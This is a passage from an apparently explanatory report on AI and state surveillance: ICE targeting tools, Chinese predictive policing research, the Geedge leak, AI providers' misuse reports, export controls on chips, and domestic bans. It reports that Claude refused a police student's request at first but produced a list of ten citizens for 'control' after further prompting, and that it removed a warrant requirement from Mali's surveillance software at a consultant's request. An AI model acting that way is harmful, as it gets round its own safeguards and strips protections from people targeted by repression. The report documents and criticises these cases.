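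The government argued that a 1996 law had always required this and that earlier administrations had failed to enforce it. Federal appeals courts have disagreed. The Fifth Circuit accepted the argument in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected it on 30 July, in an opinion by a Trump appointee who wrote that "the historical understanding of the statute is the better one".

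### Finding people to deport

ICE used the Risk Classification Assessment on people it had already arrested. In April 2025 it gave Palantir, an American data company, a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help the agency choose whom to arrest and track who had left the country. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which puts possible deportation targets on a map and opens a file on each.

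ELITE's score estimates how likely a person is to live at the address shown, so it predicts where officers will find someone rather than what that person will do. Officers can check the address by knocking on the door, although a wrong one may bring them to a stranger's home. ICE does predict behaviour with its Hurricane Score, a learned model that grades people in its electronic monitoring programme from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to abscond. ICE has published little about the model's accuracy.

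The review of foreign students was about political speech. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI, in a programme called "Catch and Revoke", to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas or other terrorist groups. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the visa cancellations, saying the government had admitted the students to study, not to disrupt campuses.

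Officials picked their targets by a much simpler method than a predictive model, according to the best evidence, which comes from a trial in Boston that July. An ICE official testified that analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that lists critics of Israel, and had written reports on roughly 100 to 200 people. In several cases Rubio then relied on a law that allows deportation when the secretary of state has reason to believe that someone's presence would seriously harm foreign policy. He predicted that harm without a model, and later events could not show that he was wrong.

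One of the people arrested was Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in her university's newspaper criticising the university's response to student demands over Gaza. A judge ordered her release in May 2025, after six weeks in detention. In September the judge in the Boston case, William Young, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The government's lawyers had denied that such a policy existed, much as ICE had in New York.

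Other rulings favored the government. In January 2026 an appeals court held that the judge who had freed Mahmoud Khalil, a leader of the protests at Columbia University, had no jurisdiction over his case. Such rulings matter to people in detention because their claims would first go to immigration courts, which are part of the Justice Department. None of these decisions settled whether the government may use AI to search students' posts.

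### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

Sania and colleagues ask whether tools like these have the same features in democracies as in autocracies. They compare Lavender, the IJOP in Xinjiang and Moscow's metro cameras with the network of number-plate cameras run by the American company Flock Safety, the facial recognition vans used by British police, and SlimmeCheck, software that Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud. They expected the features to differ by type of government, but found no clear pattern.

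Moscow's police used a metro payment system to find protesters, and American police can similarly search licence plate records that private neighbourhood associations collect. Safeguards often do little in practice, as with the 20-second check. Officers who search Flock's records must log a reason, but many enter one too vague for an auditor to use. The systems also tend to affect minorities most. In tests, SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others.

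The comparison gives a useful list of features to look for, but six cases cannot show how common they are. Sania and colleagues chose systems that fell into categories such as surveillance and predictive policing and had enough public documentation in English. Controversial systems attract the most documentation, so the sample probably contains more bad systems than a random sample would. Sania and colleagues also looked for features that help authoritarian practices and left features that restrain such practices for later research.

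Six cases also can't separate the effect of a country's government from that of a system's purpose, because the only military system is Israeli and the only welfare system is Dutch. A feature such as "widespread data integration" is also so broad that it would fit most large government databases. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes that the examples of anticipatory repression come from China and Russia while the examples of empty safeguards come from Israel and the United States, a difference that gets little emphasis in the main finding.

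SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have shut down. Amsterdam had tested it in a pilot and published the results, which showed that it did worse than the existing process. A democracy is more likely to allow such a test but does not guarantee one. ICE's tool, for example, ran for years without any published evidence that its scores predicted anything.

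## Language models and the attempt to find future dissidents, from 2023

Chicago's list, the IJOP and ICE's score mainly used facts that fit into a table, such as arrests, petrol purchases and criminal charges. But people mostly express their politics in ordinary language, in posts, messages and complaints. Security services could search this text for keywords or pay analysts to read some of it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can process far more of it than analysts could read. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that China rapidly expanded its use of advanced AI in policing, courts and prisons between 2023 and 2025.

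### What the models add

An operator can give a language model a batch of posts and ask for the same few facts about each writer. The model turns the text into rows of a table, which ordinary software can match to phone locations, contacts and police files. The model can then write up the combined record as a report. Someone working for S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. Claude returned the writers' locations, demographic groups and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each finding. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes this case and other accounts it has banned in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

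Language models mainly save labour. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. It once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Models also let officials work in languages they cannot read. Another operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and try to recruit them as informants on Uyghur fighters. But according to Ryan and colleagues, most commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for effective monitoring, so the Chinese government is backing models built for that purpose.

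### Better reading, same rare threats

A language model should make fewer mistakes than a keyword search. A search for "strike" flags people discussing lightning and misses an invitation to "take a walk" that everyone in a group understands to mean a march. A model can use the rest of the conversation to work out what the words mean. Better translation might also have kept Israeli police from arresting a Palestinian worker in 2017 over a mistranslated "good morning".

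Suppose 100 people in a population of a million are planning a protest. A keyword search finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, so only about 0.9 percent of the people it flags are planning the protest. If a language model finds the same 90 and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else, that share rises to about 8 percent, a large improvement that still leaves more than nine in ten of the flagged people wrongly flagged.

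A model can also make more errors about a person when it reads more of their text. If it misreads one harmless post in 1,000 as a threat, and its errors are independent, a person has about a 1 percent chance of being falsely flagged after it reads ten of their posts and about a 63 percent chance after it reads 1,000. People whom the police already watch closely would therefore collect more false flags than others. Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, warn that this can become a feedback loop, but they mix real cases with hypothetical ones and don't measure the loop.

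These examples concern people who have already written something down. Finding future dissidents is harder, because someone who has not yet decided to protest has not written a plan for a model to read. A developer would need records of people who later became dissidents, and officials would have to decide who counted as one. A model asked to grade people as "harmful" will return grades even if nobody has defined the word. Its confidence ratings mean little until somebody compares them with what those people went on to do.

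### The Geedge files

The best evidence that a company has tried to make such predictions with language models comes from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leak in September 2025 exposed 572 GiB of documents, source code and software from Geedge and a related research group, the MESA lab.

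*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, by Benson and Goldstein of Vanderbilt University (2026), analyses the minutes and progress reports of Geedge's research teams. The teams were exploring how language models could combine intercepted data on people's past locations, social ties and browsing. They discussed linking people's movements to their online activity in real time. They wanted to profile people considered "harmful" and anticipate what those people would do next, and with whom. According to NDTV's summary of a New York Times report on the files, the online activity included the films people watched and the books they read.

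NDTV also overstates the evidence when it writes that Geedge is "on the verge" of making the technology a reality. The files describe research, and the latest date from 2024. By then, a shortage of advanced chips seems to have led the team to shift towards knowledge graphs, which are databases of people, things and the links between them. A knowledge graph can show who knows whom, but it does not by itself forecast what anyone will do. Benson and Goldstein report no error rate and name no police force that used the predictions. They write that the system's current capabilities are unclear and that it may be less accurate than its designers hope.

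They argue that even inaccurate predictions can increase repression, because officials will pursue harmless people and everyone else will be afraid. The detentions in Xinjiang support this. Their claim that authoritarian control has traditionally been "largely reactive" is weaker, because the Stasi's crisis lists and the Chinese police's detentions before sensitive anniversaries were preemptive and came long before language models. Geedge's researchers hoped to extend this kind of preemption to a whole population without needing a huge number of analysts.

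The files also show that Geedge exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The company's established products monitor and censor internet traffic, and there is no evidence that these four countries received the predictive research. But a government that records its citizens' browsing has some of the data a predictive model would need. Benson and Goldstein worry that China could secretly gain access to data collected by Chinese-built systems abroad, but acknowledge that the files do not show this happening.

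A month before the Geedge leak, the Vanderbilt team uncovered documents from another Chinese company, GoLaxy. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, according to Defense One (2025), though nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly. GoLaxy collects social media data, builds profiles of individuals and uses AI personas to influence them, and it has run campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. The files are good evidence that companies can profile people's politics in bulk, but they provide little evidence about forecasting dissent, because GoLaxy used its profiles for persuasion.

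### What banned users asked ChatGPT to do

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of banned users, probably in China, who had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a social media monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users claimed that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of these claims. The tool did not appear to run on OpenAI's models, and most references to models in its code were to Llama, a model from Meta that anyone can download.

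OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people in that category travelled. The proposal did not define "high-risk". ChatGPT's role was to help write the proposal, and the warning system itself would not necessarily need a language model. The Golden Shield already did something similar when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing. OpenAI does not know whether anyone built the new system.

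A third case has more outside evidence. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations", which included harassing dissidents at home and abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) matched some of the reports' claims to real events, such as a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian that spread online in 2023. According to the reports, 300 people worked on these operations in one province, and teams there had tried out Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers. The reports also described using AI to monitor and profile targets and to translate and write posts. OpenAI could not confirm which models the teams had used.

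OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) reported on users who asked ChatGPT for risk assessments of public opinion about protests, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also asked it to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it.

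### Patents, announcements and trade fairs

Chinese institutions have proposed many more systems than outsiders can confirm exist. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) examines patents for predicting unrest. One, from the Fujian Police Academy, describes a system that would use cameras, sound sensors and official reports to detect a crowd as it forms. This would give police a little warning of a gathering but would not predict who will become a dissident.

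Other patents do score individuals. Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents" from reports on people's personality, emotional state and exposure to "negative cultural influences". The patent does not specify how anyone would collect data on such influences. A law university in Chongqing designed a system for petitioners that would count them as high-risk if they had

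- posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month
- gone more than a year without steady work, or had no social security
- become homeless
- stayed at home for seven days or more.

These are hand-written rules, much like the IJOP rule that marked people as suspicious if they seldom used their front door. They would flag many people who are only poor, ill or unemployed. China Media Project says it is unclear whether all of these systems will be fully deployed.

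Police announcements are somewhat better evidence. During 2025, many local police bureaus in China said they had connected DeepSeek to their systems, often to evaluate and predict risks. The bureau in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said its version could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate, and judge that the use of generative AI in such networks is still at a fairly early stage. An article published by DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, goes further and describes language models as taking over the work of officers in command centres. Ryan and colleagues' more cautious view fits the public evidence better, because announcing that a model has been installed does not show what officers do with it.

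Sellers make the boldest claims. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 advertised cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, says that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of the country's growing safety. A single national figure can't show how much of that fall was due to AI rather than to other changes that year.

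Hong Kong has so far announced only a plan. In September 2026 its leader, John Lee, proposed an "AI City Brain" to combine data from across the government. A senior official said it was not meant for watching individuals. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) points out that the project would include police systems, and calls for clear limits on access to the data.

### Documented use in China, Iran and Mali

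Anthropic's report is the strongest public evidence of actual use, because it describes what operators asked Claude to do and what Claude gave them. Its surveillance cases date from January to July 2026.

| Operator | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber police unit in a Chinese city | Social media and a government surveillance database | Daily reports on politically sensitive incidents |
| Chinese police academy student | Material for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest | Ten private citizens named for "control" |
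| Iranian security unit | 155,216 tweets | 39 opposition and diaspora accounts named |
| Consultant for Mali's state intelligence service | Designs and code for a system covering all three mobile networks | A surveillance platform that the service then deployed |

The ten names are the clearest example of preemptive repression. "Control" could mean stopping people before they delivered a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning, or watching their movements and communications. Claude refused the student's first request but produced the list after further prompting. Claude was probably sorting people the police already knew, since the request was for a routine report. Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten people, so the case documents the choice of targets but not any action against them.

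Mali's platform, Lakana 360, comes closest to the combined profiles that Geedge's researchers discussed. It covers roughly 25 million SIM cards and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, infer secret meetings and match people to the national biometric register. Claude helped write the software. A different language model, running on the service's own computers, writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Claude removed the warrant requirement from that part of the system at the consultant's request. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the platform. Nobody has published a test of how often the platform's inferences are right.

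### Cheaper surveillance and weaker suspicions

Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. Anthropic's cases support this, since nearly all the targets belonged to groups that these governments had pursued for years, such as Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong practitioners and Iranian opposition figures.

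Lower costs could still change how many people in those groups come under suspicion. An office that can investigate 100 people a month will presumably start with its strongest suspects. If it can investigate several thousand, it will also reach people against whom it has much less evidence. Unless the evidence is worthless, these people are less likely than the first 100 to be planning anything, so precision will fall.

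China's leaders also hope that AI will give them a better view of what local officials are doing. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, call AI a workaround for a fragmented security bureaucracy and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities. Unreliable reporting is likely to be one of them. Several of the Chinese patents would feed grid workers' reports into AI models, but officials under pressure do not always write honest reports, as the IJOP official who asked villagers leading questions admitted. A language model can summarise thousands of such reports in an afternoon, but it cannot determine from them how the villagers would have answered fair questions.

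## Export controls and sanctions on surveillance technology, from 1990

A government that wants to find its opponents early needs software and computers, which it often buys abroad. Other governments can stop their companies from selling these. The United States has restricted sales of police equipment to China since 1990, and the European Union has had special rules on surveillance exports since 2021. These measures have ended some sales, but there is much less evidence that they have reduced repression.

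### How an export control works

Companies can sell most products abroad without asking anyone. They need a licence when one of these applies:

- The product is on a control list, such as the EU's list of more than 1,800 items.
- The buyer is on a list of restricted customers. The main American one is the Entity List, which names foreign bodies to which companies may not export controlled goods without a licence.
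- The exporter knows, or officials have told it, that the buyer intends a forbidden use, such as building missiles.

Officials then decide under a published policy. The policy may be case-by-case review, in which they weigh each application, or a presumption of denial, in which they refuse unless the exporter gives them a strong reason to approve it.

In 2018, an American company could sell an ordinary database server to the Xinjiang police without a licence, because the server was not on the list of police equipment and the police were not on the Entity List. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added the Xinjiang police to the Entity List, and the same sale then required a licence.

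Control lists work badly for dual-use goods, which have civilian uses as well as military or repressive ones. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the surveillance tools on the EU's list are all made specifically for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have left out products with wider uses because they fear disrupting trade in legitimate security software. Some have instead adopted catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted goods when misuse is likely.

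### What American companies sold to Chinese police

After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, a US law of February 1990 suspended licences for exporting crime control equipment to China. This category includes leg irons and fingerprint systems, but not the general-purpose databases, servers and mapping software that predictive policing depends on.

Kang found that over the next decades American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to China's police, government and surveillance firms. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield police system. IBM, Oracle, HP and Esri sold mapping software that police could use to detect when blacklisted people left their province or village. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras. German, Japanese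 and Korean firms also supplied the police, but on a much smaller scale.

The most direct link to Xinjiang is a program called i2, which police use to analyse connections between people. IBM bought i2 in 2011 and licensed Landasoft, a company in Shanghai, to sell it to Chinese police. Landasoft later developed its own version, which one of its project managers described in a leaked email as "developed based on i2." In autumn 2015 Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police, and its software became part of the IJOP. Blocking further exports of a program does not undo what a local agent has already learned from selling it.

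IBM told Kang that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, had no record of any sale of i2 to the Xinjiang police, and had banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. It called its past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said it could not control how anyone misused old systems. Dell, Cisco, Intel, Thermo Fisher and Amazon Web Services said they followed export control rules. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that it knowingly supplied the army or the police when they updated the Golden Shield.

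The companies may well have obeyed the law. Four lawyers told Kang that such sales could have violated at least the spirit of the export rules, which the companies denied. Raj Bhala, a trade law specialist, saw possible violations but said he would need more facts. Still, some companies clearly knew what the police wanted. Seagate advertised in 2022 that its hard drives helped police "control key persons". "Key persons" is the official term for people on blacklists.

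### The Entity List and Xinjiang

In August 2018 the Commerce Department added 44 Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Several were research institutes of CETC, the contractor behind the IJOP, but the stated reason for the listing was a risk that the organisations were illegally obtaining goods for the military. In October 2019 the department listed 28 more for their part in repressing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, and the other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii, which makes Face++.

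By then, the mass detentions had been going on for almost three years. The department did not list the CETC subsidiary named as the IJOP's supplier until July 2021.

A listing covers American goods and some foreign goods made with American technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a strict version that the department applied to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries in October 2023. Under this version, even foreign factories that make chips for these companies need a US licence to send those chips to them. Listed companies can still make and sell their own products.

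The 2019 listings changed what American companies sold. Nvidia and Intel worked with the big camera makers until the sanctions, and IBM suspended its business with Huadi that year. According to Kang, the flow of American technology to Chinese police slowed considerably from 2019, after sanctions and public outrage. But in 2022 Dell and its subsidiary VMware were still selling cloud software and storage to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, and to bodies there that supplied police with data. In 2025 contracts to maintain older American equipment remained common, often through third parties.

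Hikvision grew despite the listings, with annual sales rising from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, while SenseTime's sales fell from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023. These figures don't isolate the effect of the Entity List, because other countries were also restricting purchases of Chinese cameras and Chinese cities were short of money. Comparing listed companies with similar unlisted ones would better measure the harm to the companies, but not whether the listings reduced the number of people police in Xinjiang could watch or detain, which no study seems to have examined.

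### Europe's rule on unlisted surveillance tools

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 added a catch-all control for surveillance tools that are not on the EU's export control list. Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence for such a tool if officials have told it that the buyer may use the tool for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that learns on its own that a buyer plans such a use must notify officials, who decide whether to require a licence.

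The rule covers only tools "specially designed" for covert surveillance. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), a tool must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Ordinary street cameras are not covered, but a system that combines them with AI might be. SIPRI doubts that facial recognition using openly visible cameras would count as covert. A platform like the IJOP would be hard to classify because its checkpoints stood in plain view, but some secretly collected identifying codes from people's phones.

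The guidelines also count an exporter as "aware" of a planned misuse only if it has positive knowledge. The mere possibility of misuse is not enough, although the exporter must have taken steps to find out. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) objects that this standard relies on companies to report facts that could lose them a sale. In October 2024 SIPRI found that the catch-all had seen little use, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it.

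In 2024, most of the 320 applications involving surveillance tools were for systems that intercept telephone and other communications, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

| Decisions on surveillance exports | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences issued | 330 | 293 |
| Applications refused | 20 | 13 |
| Share refused | 5.7% | 4.2% |

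The control may be working even though few applications are refused. Companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, and some of the buyers may be police forces that need a court's permission to tap a phone. Outsiders cannot judge the decisions without knowing which tools went to which countries. The Commission publishes the types of tool and the 71 destinations separately, and gives only totals for licences and refusals. It says that so few companies sell these tools that combined figures could identify them.

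Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU member states for their data and got it from seven. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, some of the largest exporters, refused or did not reply. The data show that Bulgaria licensed intrusion software, phone interception systems or both for Azerbaijan, and that Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda. Both buyers have a record of spying on journalists and critics. Bulgaria's ministry said it did not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments. Poland's ministry said it had checked for human rights risks in Rwanda and found none, which is hard to believe given that record.

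Human Rights Watch's report treats these licences as exports, but a licence only permits an export. The organisation's follow-up, *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), notes that the Bulgarian licences do not show whether anything was shipped.

Export controls may not cover some surveillance tools. The Swedish company MSAB sells devices that get past a phone's passcode and copy its messages, photographs and location history. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such devices may not count as surveillance items, because their makers did not design them specifically for covert use. MSAB has exported them to India, where the authorities have been accused of hacking activists' phones, though Human Rights Watch found no evidence that anyone there had misused MSAB's products.

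The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021 to agree on a common standard. In March 2023 they and about 20 other governments, including Bulgaria's, endorsed a code of conduct that commits them to consider human rights when they license surveillance exports. The code is voluntary and carries no penalties. EU refusals fell the following year, so those figures don't show that the code made licensing stricter, though the applications may also have been less risky.

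### American chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips mainly to slow China's military and AI industry, but surveillance companies use the same chips. These chips, called GPUs, can do many calculations at once, which makes them suitable for training and running AI models.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of the most powerful GPUs. Nvidia then made weaker versions for China, the A800 and H800, which the government also restricted in October 2023. The Trump administration halted sales of another weakened chip, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Twenty former officials and security experts protested that the chips would reach China's military and intelligence services no matter who bought them. Nvidia told Kang that it does not work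 with police in China and had not designed the H20 for surveillance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) relaxed controls on sales of the H200, an advanced chip, to China by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. The buyer must also screen anyone who rents computing time on the chips.

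Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the screening should keep bodies on the Entity List from using the chips, even remotely. But most Chinese police bureaus are not on that list. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the forbidden uses as military, military-intelligence and weapons-related, which leaves out ordinary policing. Officials can still weigh human rights when they review a licence.

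By May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the head of the licensing bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026), a list separate from the Entity List.

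Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The licence records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July the same bureau chief told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing had been blocking orders, and this had become a tighter limit on the H200 than US export controls. In August Beijing let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

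Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries. Quartz (2026) reports that in May the US government clarified that their foreign subsidiaries also need licences to buy advanced chips, after doubts about whether units in places such as Malaysia had been buying them without licences. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November extends the requirement to chips sent to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), so it was not yet in force in early December.

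### Did the chip rules slow Geedge?

The best evidence that chip controls affected surveillance research comes from the leaked files of Geedge, the censorship company that explored using language models to predict people's behaviour. In 2024 its researchers discussed "GPU limitations", then turned towards knowledge graphs and looked for ways to use their existing A800 chips more efficiently. Benson and Goldstein conclude that the American controls slowed Geedge's work. They accept that China will find ways around the controls, but argue that a delay gives democracies time to prepare.

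The timing is consistent with export controls causing the shortage, and a researcher's complaint about it is better evidence than a company's sales. But Benson and Goldstein also attribute the shortage to simultaneous demand from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and many start-ups. American companies, which did not face the controls, also waited months for Nvidia's best chips in 2023, so a small company like Geedge might have run short even without the controls. The controls almost certainly made the shortage in China worse, but the files do not show by how much, or whether Geedge had the money to buy more chips.

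Nvidia had designed the A800 to comply with the first version of the controls, from 2022. It was as fast as the restricted A100 at calculation but slower at exchanging data with other chips. The slower exchange matters most when a company trains a large model on many chips at once, and much less when it runs a small existing model.

Whether a shortage of chips limits surveillance depends on the task. If each person writes 3,000 tokens (short pieces of words) a day, police could use a small language model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to read them. Processing each token takes about 14 billion calculations, or 4.2 × 10¹⁹ a day for a million people. An A800 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed does about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day, so four chips are enough.

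| Daily task | A800 chips needed |
|---|---|
| Check 25 million people against 100 simple rules | 0 (an ordinary computer is enough) |
| Read one day's messages from 1 million people | about 4 |
| Read one day's messages from 1.4 billion people | about 5,400 |
| Reread the past year's messages from 1 million people | about 1,400 |
| Reread the past year's messages from 1.4 billion people | about 2 million |

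These figures are rough, and a larger model would need more chips. Judging by them, chip controls could not have prevented the IJOP, which ran largely on simple rules, and cannot stop a police force from scanning new messages. But the controls could limit a system that constantly reanalyzes all its data on a whole population. Knowledge graphs are one way to avoid that computation, because the software can extract a fact once and store it instead of processing the original text again. Geedge's change of method may therefore have saved computing power without reducing surveillance much.

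Benson and Goldstein's claim that the controls were "quietly suffocating" Beijing's surveillance ambitions is too strong. During 2025, many Chinese police bureaus announced that they had installed DeepSeek's models, and using an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### Substitutes and other sellers

Critics of export controls argue that the controls push China to make its own technology. Kang reports that Chinese companies have built on the American systems that police bought and have replaced some of them. According to James, Chinese chips dominated China's market by August 2026. If the controls hastened this, the United States may have given up influence over Chinese police suppliers in exchange for a few years' delay.

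It is hard to tell how much the controls contributed, because Beijing was promoting domestic chips long before 2022 and kept doing so after Washington loosened the rules. Benson and Goldstein say Beijing blocked the H200 orders partly to speed up domestic production and partly to gain leverage over access to better chips. So selling more American chips may not keep China dependent on them. But the restrictions after 2022 may have convinced Beijing that relying on American suppliers was dangerous, and lifting the restrictions would not undo that.

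Export controls probably work best before a country can make the technology itself. Valentin Weber, who studies China's use of American police technology, told Kang that China's capability had once been "close to zero". Broader controls in the 1990s and 2000s might therefore have delayed the Golden Shield considerably. They would also have done a lot of harm outside policing, because banks and hospitals use the same databases and servers as the police. The United States would have needed Germany, Japan and South Korea to join, because otherwise their companies could have taken some of the sales.

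Export controls can keep a country's companies from taking part in repression, even if the buyer finds another seller and repression does not fall. Some supporters would consider that reason enough for the controls. It is also a reason to control maintenance and software updates, which help keep old systems running.

Agreement among exporters is weak. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group that draws up control lists for arms and dual-use goods, has 42 members, and its decisions do not bind them. China, which is not a member, sells surveillance technology to Iran and Russia, and the Chinese company Geedge has exported its systems to four other countries. The United States can try to deny Geedge new Nvidia chips, but the company can still sell the censorship systems it has already developed.

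## Bans, court rulings and purchasing rules, from 2018

Export controls restrict what companies sell to foreign governments. Cities, courts and parliaments have also tried to limit what police in their own countries may buy and use. The domestic limits have stopped or narrowed some programmes in democracies, but many exempt national security, and governments have often loosened them later.

### City rules in the United States

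American police departments often acquired surveillance technology without asking their city councils, sometimes with federal grants or private donations. From 2016, some cities and counties required a vote first. Oakland, California, passed one of the strictest of these ordinances in 2018. Before the police acquire or use a surveillance tool, they must publish a report on its likely effects and a policy for its use. A commission of residents advises the council, which then votes. The police must report each year on how they used the tool, and residents can sue over violations.

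An ordinance like this does not by itself ban any technology, and it can be hard to enforce. San Francisco passed its own version in 2019. In 2020, without the approval of the city's elected board, its police used a business district's cameras to watch protests over the killing of George Floyd. Three activists sued and lost. The judge applied a grace period for existing technology because police had used the same cameras at a parade in 2019. In March 2024 the city's voters approved a measure that lets police try a new tool for up to a year before the board approves a policy for it.

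In June 2020, the city council of Santa Cruz, California, voted unanimously to ban facial recognition and the use of data to predict where crimes may occur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). The digital rights group EFF notes that the city had been one of the first to try such forecasts, in 2011.

The police had already dropped the software in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief, KQED reports, so the ban ended no forecasting, but it did bind later chiefs. Mills supported banning the technology "until such time that it can be peer reviewed and scientifically proven". The council can allow a tool that meets certain criteria, including that it "will not perpetuate bias". PredPol, which had its headquarters in the city, said it supported that requirement, according to Sight Magazine. Agreeing carried little risk for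 the company because there was no settled way to test for bias.

New Orleans banned predictive policing and restricted facial recognition in December 2020. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that the city's police had received live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for two years, apparently in breach of the city's rules. The council had no purchase to vote on because a nonprofit ran the network.

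### The Dutch ruling on a secret fraud score

SyRI, short for "system risk indication", was a Dutch government tool for finding possible welfare and tax fraud. It linked records on matters such as benefits, work, housing and debts, and flagged people for investigation. Officials used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil society groups and two individuals sued, and in February 2020 a court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

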